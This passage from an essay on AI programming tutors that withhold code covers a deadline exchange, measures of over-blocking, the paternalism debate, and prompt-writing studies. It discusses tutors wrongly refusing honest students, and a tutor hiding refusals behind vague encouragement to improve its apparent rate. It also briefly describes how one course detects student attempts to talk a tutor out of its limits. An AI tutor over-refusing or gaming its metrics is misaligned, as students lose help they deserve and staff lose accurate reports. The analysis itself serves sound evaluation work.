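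Finally, the tutor can refer the student to a person, who can grant an extension or notice that the student has missed three weeks of lectures. Few staff are free on the night of a deadline, so the tutor should pass on the program and the hints it has already given. Referrals also keep teachers informed. CS50 students asked an average of 0.89 questions each on the course forum in autumn 2022 and 0.28 in autumn 2023, after the course introduced the duck. The drop saves time, but it also means staff see fewer of the struggling students.

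### An exchange before a deadline

Suppose the run-length program is an ungraded practice exercise that closes at midnight. At 11:20, a student has changed the range to `range(1, len(s) + 1)`, and the program now crashes. The student writes, "I've spent two hours on this and now it's worse. Just give me the code."

The tutor could reply, "That's frustrating, but your counting works, so you're close. I'm holding back the code for now because finding this fault is the point of the exercise. Changing the range back to `range(1, len(s))` will stop the crash. Then you could put `print(count, out)` just before `return out` and run `AAABB`. What has the function counted but not written?"

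In this reply, the tutor admits that it is withholding something and says why. It also undoes the change that made things worse and sets a task that takes less than a minute. The program prints `2 A3`, and the student writes, "It forgot the Bs. Why?" The student has now tried the step and found the symptom, so the tutor moves to the next level of hint. It shows the function that splits a string at commas and asks which line saves the last word and why that line comes after the loop.

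The student answers that no comma follows the last word, then realizes that nothing follows the last run either. If the student asks how to get the last character, the tutor can show `s[-1]`, because the student has already found the missing step. The student adds the line, and `AAABB` passes, but the program now crashes on the empty string. The tutor asks what the last character of an empty string is, and the student adds the guard.

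The student might instead reply, "I don't care, I need the code." The tutor should still try the comma example once, since repeating the first question would be pointless. If the student works on it and is still stuck ten minutes before midnight, the tutor can show the guarded line and ask why it belongs after the loop. For graded homework, the tutor would keep to the same limit on help that applies to everyone, and tell the student when the solution will be available and whom to ask about an extension.

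### Counting over-blocking

*Over-blocking* means refusing or cutting help that an honest student should have received. Suppose a student writes, "Give me the code for the last character of a string." This is a syntax question, but a filter that blocks the phrase "give me the code" would refuse it. *EduGuard* checks each request for high-risk phrases and also classifies it by type. The classification matters because a list of phrases can't distinguish this question from a request for the whole function.

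Measures against manipulation can also block honest students. Some students try to talk a tutor out of its limits, for instance by claiming special permission or disguising the request. CS50's software checks each message for unusual patterns of characters. If it finds any, it has the duck's own language model check, in a separate request, whether the message is an attack, and ends the session if the model classifies it as one. Broken programs can contain strange strings of symbols too, so ending the session is harsh if the model is wrong. It is usually enough to treat such a message like any other request for the answer and offer the same next step.

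To measure over-blocking, a course team has to read requests and decide which ones deserved more help than they got:

over-blocking rate = requests wrongly refused or cut / all requests that deserved help

Suppose a tutor receives 2,000 requests in a week and openly refuses or cuts its help for 160 of them. Staff read all 160 and decide that 60 deserved more. They also read a random 200 of the other 1,840. In this sample, 184 requests deserved help, but 10 of them received a reply too vague to act on. Scaled up to all 1,840, that makes about 1,693 deserving requests and 92 vague replies:

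over-blocking rate = (60 + 92) / (60 + 1,693) ≈ 8.7%

If the team had counted only the open refusals, it would have reported 3.4%. A tutor can therefore improve its apparent rate by replacing refusals with empty encouragement. The team should also calculate the share of refusals that were mistakes, which here is 60 of 160, or 37.5%. A low overall rate can hide that the tutor often unfairly turns away students who ask bluntly.

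The hard part is agreeing on how much help a student should have received. Liu and colleagues asked 29 people who had taught CS50 to compare the duck's usual replies with those from a stricter prompt, which told it to ask leading questions and not to diagnose errors. On debugging requests, they preferred the usual reply 53% of the time and the stricter one 46%. Those with at least two semesters' experience preferred the stricter one, by 52% to 46%. One person who chose a more generous reply noted that it could help "during points of stress". At least two people should therefore label the requests, using the limit on help that applied at the time.

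Logs can provide an earlier warning. A student who repeats a question immediately, or leaves after a refusal without submitting again, may have needed more help. Persistent failure is also a reason to look more closely, though a high pass rate isn't the goal. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (Balakrishnan, Kway and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor that 907 students in Singapore used for data structures and algorithms. Pass rates were mostly between 23% and 57% on problems where the tutor gave only indirect nudges, compared with 76.5% to 91.5% on problems with an ordinary chat that also withheld code.

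The researchers did not match the problems for difficulty, so the nudges may not have caused the gap. Still, 62.2% of the students succeeded less than 30% of the time, and survey respondents' motivation to continue was barely above neutral. The researchers warn of learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because nothing they do seems to work. They suggest adjusting the help to each student instead of withholding the same amount from everyone.

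### The objection that withholding is paternalistic

Adult students can decide how to study, and a tutor that refuses a direct request for the answer overrides that decision. The tutor also has less information about the student than the student does. Some students who ask for a solution have already solved the exercise and want to compare their work, and others want a worked example.

One reply is that courses already restrict students through set exercises and closed-book exams, and students accept this when they enroll. Another is that students are poor judges of how much they learn from AI, as those in the Turkish experiment were. Some students even want the restriction, including one of Kapoor and colleagues' students, who wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy".

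These replies justify withholding the solution at first, but not forever or without explanation. A student who has finished the exercise gains nothing from a refusal. Sapoglu and Mohamed suggest telling students why the tutor holds back and letting them choose or adjust the level of help. This seems right for ungraded practice, provided that the tutor withholds the solution by default.

Small obstacles evidently affect what students do, even if they can't stop a determined one. So withholding an answer can have an effect even when students can get it elsewhere, contrary to the other version of the objection. The survey of CodeAid's users shows that getting answers elsewhere is common, but students don't take every answer they can get. Half of those with a "See Solution" button never pressed it, and in the experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, students requested solutions less often when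 they couldn't copy and paste.

Students also need a reason to prefer the tutor. Students in Linz particularly valued that it used their code and the course materials. One CodeAid user noted that ChatGPT sometimes used functions the course hadn't covered. If a tutor lacks these advantages and also withholds the answer, students will probably use ChatGPT instead. For graded homework, the objection is largely correct. No setting in the tutor can guarantee that students wrote their own programs, so instructors who need to know whether students can program have to test them under supervision.

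### Teaching students to ask for guidance

Since students will use chatbots without guardrails anyway, a course can teach them to ask for hints instead of solutions. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in an introductory course at the University of Toronto Mississauga in autumn 2025. They randomly assigned 1,024 students to four kinds of instruction and analyzed the 431 who completed every stage.

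One group read a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor, not a shortcut. A second read comic strips in which a student wrote good prompts. A third chose the parts of a good prompt from several options, and a fourth also wrote each part and received automatic feedback. To measure the effect, the researchers asked students to write a prompt that would help someone learn from a faulty program or similar problem. They gave points for six elements: the AI's role, the learner's level, the context, the difficulty, what the AI must not reveal, and how it should teach.

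| | Reminder | Comic strips | Choosing parts | Choosing and writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 0.9 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 11.1 minutes | 36.9 minutes |
| Gain in prompt score immediately afterwards | 8 points | 39 points | 45 points | 51 points |
| Gain six weeks later | 6 points | 15 points | 17 points | 24 points |
| Final exam score | 67.2% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 71.0% |

All groups started at about 24% of the maximum prompt score, and all still wrote better prompts six weeks later, on paper and without AI. The comic strips seem to make the best use of time, because they took about three minutes and produced well over half of the longest lesson's lasting gain. But no group went without instruction, so the small gain from the reminder may partly reflect ordinary experience during the semester.

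The exam scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.34), and a difference of more than about 7.6 percentage points between any two groups is unlikely. Writing a good prompt when a test asks for one is also easier than choosing to write one on the night of a deadline. Students in all groups said they had asked AI for this kind of help more than once a week on average, but the researchers had no logs to confirm it. The instruction telling the AI what not to reveal was among the elements that declined most over the six weeks. A course could give students a short prompt to save and reuse, such as "Ask me one question about my program and don't tell me the fix."

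Valle Torre and colleagues did have logs of pupils' messages. Halfway through the course, they held a class discussion about the difference between asking for understanding and asking for a solution, then talked briefly with each pupil about their own messages. Among the 14 pupils with data from before and after, the share of messages seeking solutions fell significantly. The average grade rose from 7.28 to 7.56, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.083). One pupil went from mostly asking for solutions to mostly asking for explanations, but their grade fell from 5.50 to 4.37. The researchers suspect that better questions were not enough to make up for gaps in basic knowledge. A pupil like this may need a teacher to find and fill those gaps.
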